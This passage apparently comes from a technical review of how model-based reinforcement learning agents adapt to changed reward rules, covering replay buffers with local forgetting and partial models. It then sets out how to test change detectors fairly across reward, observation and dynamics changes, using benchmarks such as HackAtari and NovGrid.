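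### Results from 2020 to 2022

A planner that keeps exact tables passes easily. Van Seijen and colleagues tested such a planner, which estimates every transition and reward and recomputes all values at each step. Its regret was 0 even when its model learned ten times more slowly, or when an irrelevant variable made the state space five times larger. Sarsa, a standard method that learns values without a model, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

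Models that predict several steps ahead did much worse. Regret was about 1,700 steps for a one-step model, 24,900 for a two-step model and 34,800 for a five-step model. Yet the five-step model was the fastest of the three when the agents learned the second task from scratch, so a design that speeds up learning on one task can make later repairs slower.

MuZero, which had reached record scores on Atari games by planning with a learned model, was the first deep agent tested. In a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered cart must climb a hill, its best regret was about 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that searches for a good sequence of actions at every step, never learned the original task, so its test was inconclusive.

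Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a version of Reacher, in which the agent sees images of a two-jointed arm and moves its tip onto a target. This version had two targets in opposite corners, and the agent received a reward for every step the tip spent on either one. Both agents learned the first task, but neither adapted after the reward cut.

Each agent ran in two versions. One kept its replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it trains its models. For the other, the researchers emptied the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The second version is in effect an agent that detects the change perfectly and then discards all its stored experience.

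Maps of DreamerV2's predicted reward at every position of the arm show why both versions failed. With the old buffer, the model overestimated the reward at the first target, even after the agent could start anywhere again. With the emptied buffer, the model predicted the reward correctly at the first target but not in the rest of the map. All the agent's data now came from the zone, so the network forgot what it had learned about other places, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

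A reward model that minimizes squared error predicts the average of the rewards stored for a target. If a fraction $f$ of the stored visits to the first target date from before its reward fell from 4 to 1, the model predicts $4f + (1-f)$, which is below the second target's reward of 2 only when $f$ is less than a third. An agent with 10,000 old visits in its buffer therefore needs more than 20,000 new ones before it prefers the second target. DreamerV3's reward head would have the same problem, because it would split its probability between 4 and 1 and the average would be the same.

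### Four ways to fail

From these experiments and some smaller ones, Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure.

| What goes wrong | What happens after the cut | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning updates only the value of the state the agent is in | Places outside the zone keep their old values, so the agent still heads for the first end point | Updating values at states from the whole environment |
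| The model predicts several steps ahead and absorbs the old policy | The model predicts that a step towards the second end point leads back again, because the old policy always turned round | A model that predicts one step at a time |
| A large replay buffer keeps outdated rewards | The first end point stays overvalued | Removing the outdated rewards |
| A small replay buffer loses experience from other places | A neural network forgets the second end point | Keeping some experience from everywhere |

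The two planning failures appeared in an experiment with three small tabular agents that learned the first task about equally fast. Only the agent with a one-step model and value updates at random states adapted to the new reward. The other two ended up walking back and forth and earned almost nothing. Even Sarsa did better than those two, because it kept going to the first end point and collecting its reward of 1.

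MuZero has a variant of the first problem. It stores a value target for each state it visits and later trains on the stored targets, but nothing refreshes the targets for states outside the zone. Wan and colleagues believe this partly explains MuZero's poor result.

A larger buffer makes one of these two problems worse, and a smaller buffer makes the other worse. Wan and colleagues avoided both by using a linear model whose features each cover a small part of the state space, so that learning in one place hardly affects predictions elsewhere. Their agent, a modified version of Dyna, came close to the best possible return on Mountain Car, even when half of its actions had random effects. A neural-network version failed at every buffer size they tried. If it trained long enough inside the zone, it completely forgot the second end point's reward.

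### Local forgetting

After a reward-only change, the images and actions in the replay buffer are still correct, and so are most of the rewards. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that takes advantage of this by deleting old experience only in places where new experience arrives.

1. At the start of training, the agent acts at random. A network learns to turn each state into a vector, so that states one action apart lie close together and other states lie far apart. The network then stays fixed.
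2. When the agent takes a new step, it compares the vector of its current state with all the stored ones and finds those within a set distance.
3. If this neighbourhood already holds its maximum number of steps, the agent deletes the oldest of them.
4. The agent stores the new step.

Suppose each neighbourhood can hold at most ten experiences. After seven visits to the first end point, its neighbourhood holds three old rewards of 4 and seven new rewards of 1, which average 1.9. The second end point now looks better, and three more visits to the first remove the remaining old rewards. The number of visits needed no longer depends on how long the agent trained before the change. Experience from the rest of the environment stays in the buffer because the agent has nothing to replace it with.

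PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, so deleting one step would leave a gap. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues therefore keep two buffers. One stores states and forgets locally, and the other stores whole trajectories. When a state drops out of the first buffer, the agent blanks out its reward in the second. For training, the agent draws a random state from the first buffer and reads the sequence that starts there in the second. Where the reward is blank, the reward loss is zero, but the images and actions at that step still train the dynamics and the encoder.

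Blanking the reward alone is correct only if the dynamics have not changed, which the method assumes but does not check. If the controls had also reversed, training on the same sequences would keep teaching the model the buttons' old effects.

With the local-forgetting buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best possible return on the Reacher test. DreamerV2 also did so in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes. With this buffer, its reward model correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5, the average of the old and new rewards. With a small ordinary buffer, its prediction was correct at the first target but no longer at the second.

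The method also worked with a neural-network version of Dyna. On an 8-by-8 grid with 256 distinct states, its buffer held 100 steps per state, or about 25,600 in all, compared with 1.8 million for the best ordinary buffer. The two largest ordinary buffers briefly came close to the best return, when they already held more new rewards than old ones for the first end point and still had plenty of data from the rest of the grid, but their performance then declined.

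Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues reported in 2023 that, as far as they knew, these results were the first to show a deep model-based agent passing the test. They also listed limitations. Random actions were enough to explore their environments, and the Reacher agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the dynamics changed too, the distances between states would change and the fixed network would no longer measure them correctly.

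Random rewards add another difficulty, because local forgetting discards good data even when nothing has changed. The number of steps it keeps therefore has to suit the noise in the rewards. In the two-platform room, an average over ten stored visits to the left platform varies by about 0.095 from chance alone, which does little harm when the platforms' mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.1. The Mountain Car experiment kept only one step per neighbourhood. A reward model trained that way in the room would predict 0 after every unrewarded visit.

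### Partial models

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the reward model. After some random exploration, their agent groups states by the rewards they give. In every run it found three groups: the first end point, the second end point and everything else. Each group has its own reward head and its own list of stored steps, but all three share the encoder and dynamics model. The agent trains on equal samples from the three lists, so plentiful experience from one region can't crowd out the rest.

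This agent detects changes with a classifier that takes each state and its reward and labels the pair as one of the known groups or as anomalous. To train the classifier to recognize anomalies, the agent creates artificial examples by replacing real rewards with values it has never received. When the classifier labels a step anomalous, the agent finds the group the state belongs to, empties that group's list, freezes the rest of the model and retrains only that group's reward head.

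The agent with partial models and the one with local forgetting both passed the test on Mountain Car, the small grid and both versions of Reacher, but the agent with partial models adapted much faster. It needed about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. The result held when the researchers added noise to the rewards, and when they also made the zone around the first end point slippery after the change. The slippery version is probably weak evidence about how the agent handles changes in dynamics. The agent had frozen its dynamics model, so it never learned about the slipping, but the best plan from outside the zone was to avoid the zone anyway.

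The comparison doesn't show that the alarm caused the difference, because the separate heads and balanced sampling changed at the same time. Testing an agent with partial models and no alarm would settle this, but Alver and colleagues didn't do so. They also don't report a false alarm rate.

Their classifier suits the LoCA test especially well, because the end points had never given a reward of 1 before the cut. It would probably miss the payout swap, because rewards of 0 and 1 are both familiar on both platforms and only their frequency changes. An agent like this could instead use a cumulative sum on the reward residual as its alarm and keep the rest of the design.

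### Newer agents

No published LoCA result for DreamerV3 or any later agent seems to exist as of October 2026. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3, but they took their Dreamer agents and settings from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2. There is some reason to expect the old problem to persist, because the DreamerV3 implementation used in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) keeps a million steps in its replay buffer by default, so outdated rewards would stay there for a long time.

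*Adaptive World Models* (2024) tests Dreamer agents on a reward-only change by varying the target speed of simulated runners between episodes. A standard Dreamer agent fails in these experiments. Some runs put a heavier weight on the reward loss so that the many values in each observation don't outweigh the reward. Because the agents could go anywhere after the change, the experiments test ordinary relearning more than planning from a local change.

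*Mars* (2024) puts a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter into versions of the game with altered terrain, survival rules or task requirements. The agent's reward fell from 11.5 in the normal game to 5.3 with altered terrain and 1.2 with all three alterations, but these alterations change much more than the reward function. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in its dynamics, and lists changes to the reward function as future work.

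Correcting the reward model may also not be enough, because Dreamer's separate policy network still has to learn from the corrected model. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) examines agents of this type that learned several tasks in sequence and never cleared their buffers. Their reward heads and value estimates for old tasks survived, and only the policy's behaviour decayed. With the world model frozen, ordinary training inside the model's simulations recovered a lost skill in none of three runs, while training the policy to imitate its own successful simulated attempts recovered it in all three. Three runs are few, and they tested recovering an old skill, not responding to a new reward. Still, anyone who repairs a reward head should check the agent's actions as well as its predictions.

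### What an alarm adds

Local forgetting passes the LoCA test without detecting the change, so it has no threshold to set, no detection delay and no false alarms. An explicit alarm seems unnecessary if the only goal is to adapt to a lower reward in a place the agent keeps visiting.

An alarm is useful for other reasons, most clearly because it lets someone stop the agent. If the reward sensor fails, local forgetting replaces correct records with false zeros, but an alarm gives a person time to check the sensor first.

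The agent may also need to recheck rewards in places other than where it detected the change. In LoCA, the reward at the second end point stays at 2, so the agent's stored value for it is still correct. After the payout swap, though, local forgetting corrects only the left platform, so the agent has stored averages of about 0.1 for both platforms and no good reason to try the right one. An alarm on the left suggests that other stored rewards may be out of date too, so the agent can use a few steps to check them. An exploration bonus for prediction errors doesn't help here until the agent has visited the right platform once after the swap.

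If the old rule may return, the agent can store its reward model before replacing it. Suppose the payouts have swapped before and the agent kept a reward model for each rule. Once an alarm identifies the swap, which takes about five visits at the threshold of $\ln 1000$, the agent can load the other model. It then has the right payout for both platforms, including the one it hasn't visited since the swap. With local forgetting, the agent would have deleted the old rewards and would need to relearn them after every swap.

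Yang and colleagues measured how much it matters whether old conditions come back. They changed the dynamics, but not the rewards, of a simulated walker controlled by a DreamerV3 agent. One version of the agent trained on its full buffer, and the other trained on only the newest 10,000 steps. The table gives each version's average return after the change, over five runs.

| What happened to the walker | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 steps |
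|---|---|---|
| Its actuators dropped to half strength for good | 177 | 323 |
| One actuator failed for good | 232 | 404 |
| Its actuators alternated between half and full strength | 481 | 290 |
| Nothing | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data nearly doubled the return after the permanent changes but reduced it by 40% when the old dynamics kept coming back. Discarding helped when the actuators lost half their strength but not when they lost 40%. A third version, which gave less weight to stored steps that the current model predicted badly, did no better than the full buffer after the permanent changes. This may be because a model still training on old steps keeps predicting them well, so its error doesn't show which ones are out of date.

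### What a false alarm costs

How much reward a false alarm loses depends on what the agent does next. If nothing has changed, a trip to the right platform loses 0.72 in discounted reward. Stopping the agent for a check loses whatever it would have earned in that time. Discarding experience can lose more. In Yang and colleagues' test with no change, training only on recent steps reduced the return by about a fifth. That agent discarded old data throughout the run, so a false alarm that emptied the buffer once would probably reduce the return by less.

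An agent does worst when it re-estimates rewards using only the data that set off the alarm. Suppose four consecutive unrewarded visits to the left platform set off a false alarm, and the agent deletes its old rewards for that platform and estimates the reward from those four visits. Its estimate is 0, and its stored value for the right platform is 0.1, so it moves to the right and earns 0.1 per step instead of 0.9. Its predictions there are correct, so its reward residual averages zero and no further alarm goes off. It stays there until random exploration takes it back to the left platform and it finds that the platform still gives rewards.

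A cautious repair avoids this by keeping the old reward model and its data while training a second reward head on rewards that arrive after the alarm. The agent stays on the left platform for another ten visits and compares the two heads. If the payouts have swapped, the new head will predict the rewards far better, and the agent will have lost about eight units of reward by waiting. If the alarm was false, the agent deletes the new head and has lost nothing.

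The agent can also weight old and new data by how much the reward seems to have changed. Yang and colleagues derive the best weight for estimating a single number from $n_o$ old and $n_f$ new measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, when the true value has moved by $M$. The old average should get the weight

$$w_{\text{old}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n_f}{n_o}+\dfrac{n_f M^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

The derivation is for dynamics, but it also applies to rewards. Take 1,000 old visits to the left platform, five new ones and a noise variance of 0.09. If the payout has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, the old average should get a weight of 3%. If it has fallen only to 0.8, the old average should get 64%, because five visits are too few to measure such a small drop. The agent doesn't know $M$ and has to estimate it from the same few visits, so if the estimate is low right after an alarm, the agent should collect more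 data before deleting anything.

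## Testing whether a detector tells the two kinds of change apart

A false alarm can make an agent throw away good records, and an alarm that misidentifies the cause can make it retrain the wrong model. Anyone choosing a detector needs to know how often it catches each kind of change, how often it raises false alarms, and how often it identifies the right cause. Published evaluations rarely report all three, and several include no reward-only changes.

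### Four kinds of run and two alarms

A basic test needs runs in which the tester changes only the reward function, only the observation function, only the dynamics, or nothing. The detector has one alarm on the reward residual and one on the observation error, so there are eight combinations of run type and alarm.

| What the tester changes | Reward alarm | Observation alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function only (payouts swap) | Should go off | Should stay silent |
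| Observation function only (walls repainted) | Should stay silent | Should go off |
| Dynamics only (controls reverse) | Should stay silent | Should go off |
| Nothing | Should stay silent | Should stay silent |

The alarm should stay silent in five of the eight cells, and these matter as much as the other three. A detector that sets off both alarms at any disturbance gets those three right but gives no information about the cause. If its reward alarm goes off after a repainting, somebody may retrain a reward model that was correct. The plots for Reactive Exploration covered only cells in which an error should rise, so they can't rule out this behaviour.

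Every alarm sometimes goes off by chance, so an alarm counts as silent here if it goes off about as often as it does in the unchanged runs. If the reward alarm goes off in 18% of the unchanged runs, it should go off in about 18% of the repainted ones too. With 250 runs of each kind, the difference between the two percentages has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A rate of 30% after repainting would therefore be good evidence that the reward model no longer recognises the platforms.

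Repainted walls and reversed controls produce the same pattern in the table, so the two alarms can't tell them apart. In the room, the arrival gap can. If a detector doesn't measure the arrival gap, the tester should count only two causes, a changed reward rule and anything else.

### What to measure

Detection delay should be counted from the first step on which the change could be observed, as Zollicoffer and colleagues do. For a reward-only change, this is when the agent first receives a reward under the new rule in a place where it differs from the old one. The wait before that step depends on the environment and the policy, not on the detector. The agent can still lose reward during this wait, so the total delay since the change is also worth reporting.

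Average delay is not enough to judge a detector, because one that goes off at random on half of all steps has an average delay of one step. Averaging only over the changes that a detector caught also makes it look better than it is, because the hardest cases are left out. The tester should fix a window in advance, say 200 steps, count a change as missed if no alarm comes within it, and report the share of missed changes alongside the delay.

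The unchanged runs give the number of false alarms per thousand steps, with the detector restarted after each alarm. These runs have to be long, because $n$ steps without an alarm rule out only rates above about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence, if false alarms are independent). A run of 1,000 steps without an alarm is therefore compatible with a rate as high as three per thousand steps. The payout test with a threshold of $\ln 1000$ gives a false alarm about every 9,220 visits, so collecting ten takes about 92,000 visits.

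The last measure is the share of alarms that the detector attributes to the right cause. Every alarm in a run where the environment doesn't change counts as wrong. This share ignores missed changes, so a detector can score well by raising alarms only for easy changes.

### How one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 runs of 200 steps each in the two-platform room. The agent always presses "go left" and its models are frozen. Any change happens at the start of the run. The tester has collected few payout changes, so the controls are reversed in 250 runs, the walls are repainted in 250, the payouts are swapped in 50, and nothing changes in the other 450.

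One detector uses only the pictures, applying the cumulative-sum test to latent surprise with a threshold of $\ln 1000$, which gives a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps. The other adds a cumulative-sum test on the payouts, with a threshold low enough that three unpaid visits in a row set it off. The table gives the expected number of runs with at least one alarm, assuming that the reward model still recognises the repainted platforms.

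| What happens | Runs | Alarms, pictures only | Alarms, pictures and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 450 | 18 | 95 |
| Payouts swap | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Controls reverse | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Walls repainted | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Runs judged correctly | 1,000 | 934 | 905 |

The detector that uses only pictures is more accurate than the one that also uses rewards (93.4% against 90.5%), but it misses 48 of the 50 payout swaps and catches the other two by chance. It also assigns the right cause to a larger share of its alarms, 96% (500 of 520) against 85% (550 of 645), if the cause is taken from whichever alarm goes off first. Its accuracy would rise to 98% if the test had no payout swaps.

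Reporting each row separately reveals the problem. If the tester must give a single number, the average of the four rows' success rates is better than overall accuracy because it doesn't depend on how many runs of each kind the test contains. This average is 75% for the detector that uses only pictures and 95% for the other.

The second detector's main problem is its false alarm rate, about 1.2 per thousand steps against 0.2 for the first. Raising its reward threshold so that it takes four unrewarded visits in a row to raise an alarm lowers the rate to about 0.3 and adds 1.2 visits to the detection delay.

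### Test environments that can change one thing alone

Atari games can supply a test for every row of the grid. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters these games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars and other cells control their movement, so a tester can change the colours without changing the movement, or the reverse. Users can also replace the game's reward with one computed at each step by a short program they write.

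Atari games show the score on the screen, so a change in reward might also change the picture. Delfosse and colleagues don't discuss this, but the reward programs in their paper read the game's state without writing to its memory. The game should therefore keep scoring by its old rules, whatever reward the agent receives. With a fixed policy, the pictures would then be the same before and after the reward changes, making this a reward-only change.

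Their own reward experiment didn't test detection, because the reward didn't change partway through training. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write a reward program for Seaquest, a submarine game, that would encourage rescuing divers, and trained PPO agents on it. The program gave 0.1 for picking up a diver, 0.05 for destroying an enemy and −0.1 for a collision. Testing detection would require training an agent on the game's own score and then switching to these rewards.

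This switch would also be too easy to detect, because Atari scores are whole numbers and a reward of 0.05 would stand out. A harder test assigns familiar reward values to different events, as the payout swap does.

Custom reward programs need checking in an unchanged game first. Delfosse and colleagues' example for Skiing gives a reward of 100 whenever a counter in the game's memory changes. The counter starts at 32 and falls as the skier passes gates. The program doesn't reset its stored copy of the counter between episodes, so it would apparently also give 100 when the counter jumps back to 32 at the start of the next episode. A reward model that hadn't learned this would produce a large residual there, and the tester might blame the detector.

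HackAtari's other changes are useful for the cells where a detector should not raise an alarm, because they lower an agent's score without changing the rules for earning points. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, the average score of trained PPO agents fell from 1,838 to 0. In Freeway, painting all the cars black cut it from 31.4 to 24.6. Human players, who had practised only on the original games, scored higher in both altered versions. A monitor that tracks total reward would probably raise an alarm in either game, but one that tracks the reward residual should not.

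In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) add sudden changes to MiniGrid, starting from an episode the user chooses. In one of their 11 examples, the door stops opening with the yellow key and starts opening with the blue one. They assume the agent's task stays the same, and leave changes to goals and rewards to future work because these belong more to research on agents that learn many tasks. One example does move the goal, but the goal is a visible square, so the picture changes along with the reward.

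A change to the lava in the same environments looks closer to a reward change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes a version in which stepping on lava at first brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and later the lava is safe. The dynamics therefore change too, because the episode no longer ends. A tester could remove only the penalty and still end the episode when the agent steps on lava, but the policy would have to step on lava occasionally for the change to be detectable.

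*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a Minecraft-like grid world in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. The environment has a separate cost function, which assigns costs such as 1 for a step and 5 for breaking a tree. The paper lists altered costs and altered dynamics as different kinds of change. If the agent receives these costs as negative rewards, raising the cost of breaking a tree from 5 to 10 would change only the reward. None of the five changes in the paper's experiments is a reward-only change. They include trees that only an axe can break and a crafting table that catches fire.

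Their results also suggest that two of the four agents would learn nothing from a change in costs alone. These two follow a plan and start learning only when one of their actions fails. They didn't react to a new chest that held all the ingredients, because its arrival didn't make any action fail. An action that costs more still works, so it wouldn't make them start learning either.

Both test beds include measures of adaptation, such as how far performance falls after a change and how long it takes to recover. These measures don't show whether or when an agent detected the change, so an agent with no detector would score well if it relearned quickly.

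Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the latent-surprise detector on changes from both NovGrid and HackAtari but used none of HackAtari's altered rewards, so they didn't test reward-only changes either. The tests of HYDRA also left them out. Alegre and colleagues tested such changes with new target speeds, Greenberg and Mannor with higher control costs, and Dick and colleagues with tasks that differ only in their rewards. But each of those detectors gives only one kind of alarm, so their tests can't show whether it would identify the right cause. The LoCA test changes only a reward, but it measures adaptation rather than detection.

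### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model usually receives all its observations as text, including feedback on its performance, so a change in the feedback rule can raise its observation prediction error. To keep the two signals apart, a tester has to record the model's prediction error on the feedback text separately from its error on all other text.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the late 1940s, changes the feedback rule but not the cards. The participant places each card under one of four key cards, which differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and is told only whether the placement was right. After a run of correct placements, the rule changes without warning, for instance from colour to shape. If a model had assigned "right" a probability of 0.95, the surprise is 3.0 nats for "wrong" and 0.05 nats for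 another "right".

In the full set of 64 cards, colour and shape lead to the same key card a quarter of the time, and on those cards the old rule still earns a "right". The delay should therefore be counted from the first card on which the two rules disagree. The test is also famous, so a language model's training data probably included descriptions of it, and the model may predict the switch. A tester should use new kinds of cards and vary the number of correct placements before the change.

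Evaluations of working agents tend to hold the goal constant. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tests command-line agents after something in the software around them has changed. By the paper's definition, the instruction and the grading program stay the same, so the reward-only row is empty here too. Changing only the grader would fill that row, but the agent would need to receive grades while it works or across repeated tasks, because a single grade at the end comes too late for it to respond.

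### Controls for a fair test

The tester should keep the policy fixed while measuring, because an agent that keeps learning after a payout swap can set off the observation alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues used the same policy for every detector in their comparison, so that all of them monitored the same behaviour.

If the policy is fixed and ignores rewards, the tester can produce reward-only runs without collecting new experience. The agent would have taken the same path under either reward rule, so the tester can copy a recorded run and, from some step on, replace its rewards with ones drawn from the new rule. Both versions then have the same visits. If the detector also uses the same random draws in both, its observation alarm must go off at the same steps. Any difference means that reward information is affecting the observation signal, perhaps because the world model is still training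 or takes past rewards as input.

A similar trick works for repainted walls if the policy receives the original pictures and the monitor receives the repainted ones. Testing changes in dynamics requires new runs because the agent ends up in different places.

The test should also account for how often the agent meets each change. Suppose an agent spends one step in ten on the right platform and the payout rule changes only there. A reward alarm that needs five visits to the platform then takes about 50 steps to go off, while reversed controls affect every step. Comparing the two delays in steps would make the reward alarm look slow only because the policy rarely visits the platform. The tester can either choose changes that the agent meets equally often or report each delay in visits to the altered situation.

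Testers should hide any on-screen score during both training and testing. If the score is visible when the game's scoring rule changes, the display follows the new rule, and a reward model that has learned to predict reward from the digits will predict the new rewards correctly. Its reward prediction error stays near zero, while the unexpected digits may trigger the alarm for observation prediction error. The detector would then catch the change but report the wrong cause. The score has to be hidden during training too, because hiding it only during the test would itself change the observations.

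A test needs several trained agents, because the same training method can give quite different results with different random seeds. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, one type of agent took an average of 351,000 steps to adapt to a new trading rule, with a standard deviation of 237,000 across ten seeds. The standard error of that average is about 75,000 steps, and with three seeds it would be about 137,000. A detector's results can also vary by seed, because it relies on trained models. A thousand runs with one agent measure only how well the alarms work with that agent's reward model, which may have learned the old payouts unusually well or badly.

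Finally, the tester should set all thresholds from unchanged runs before looking at any altered ones, so that knowing the changes doesn't influence the thresholds. Zollicoffer and colleagues point to this risk in their own field, since researchers have to know the changes to build the test. They note that they developed their methods before choosing Atari and the simulated bodies as sources of changes.
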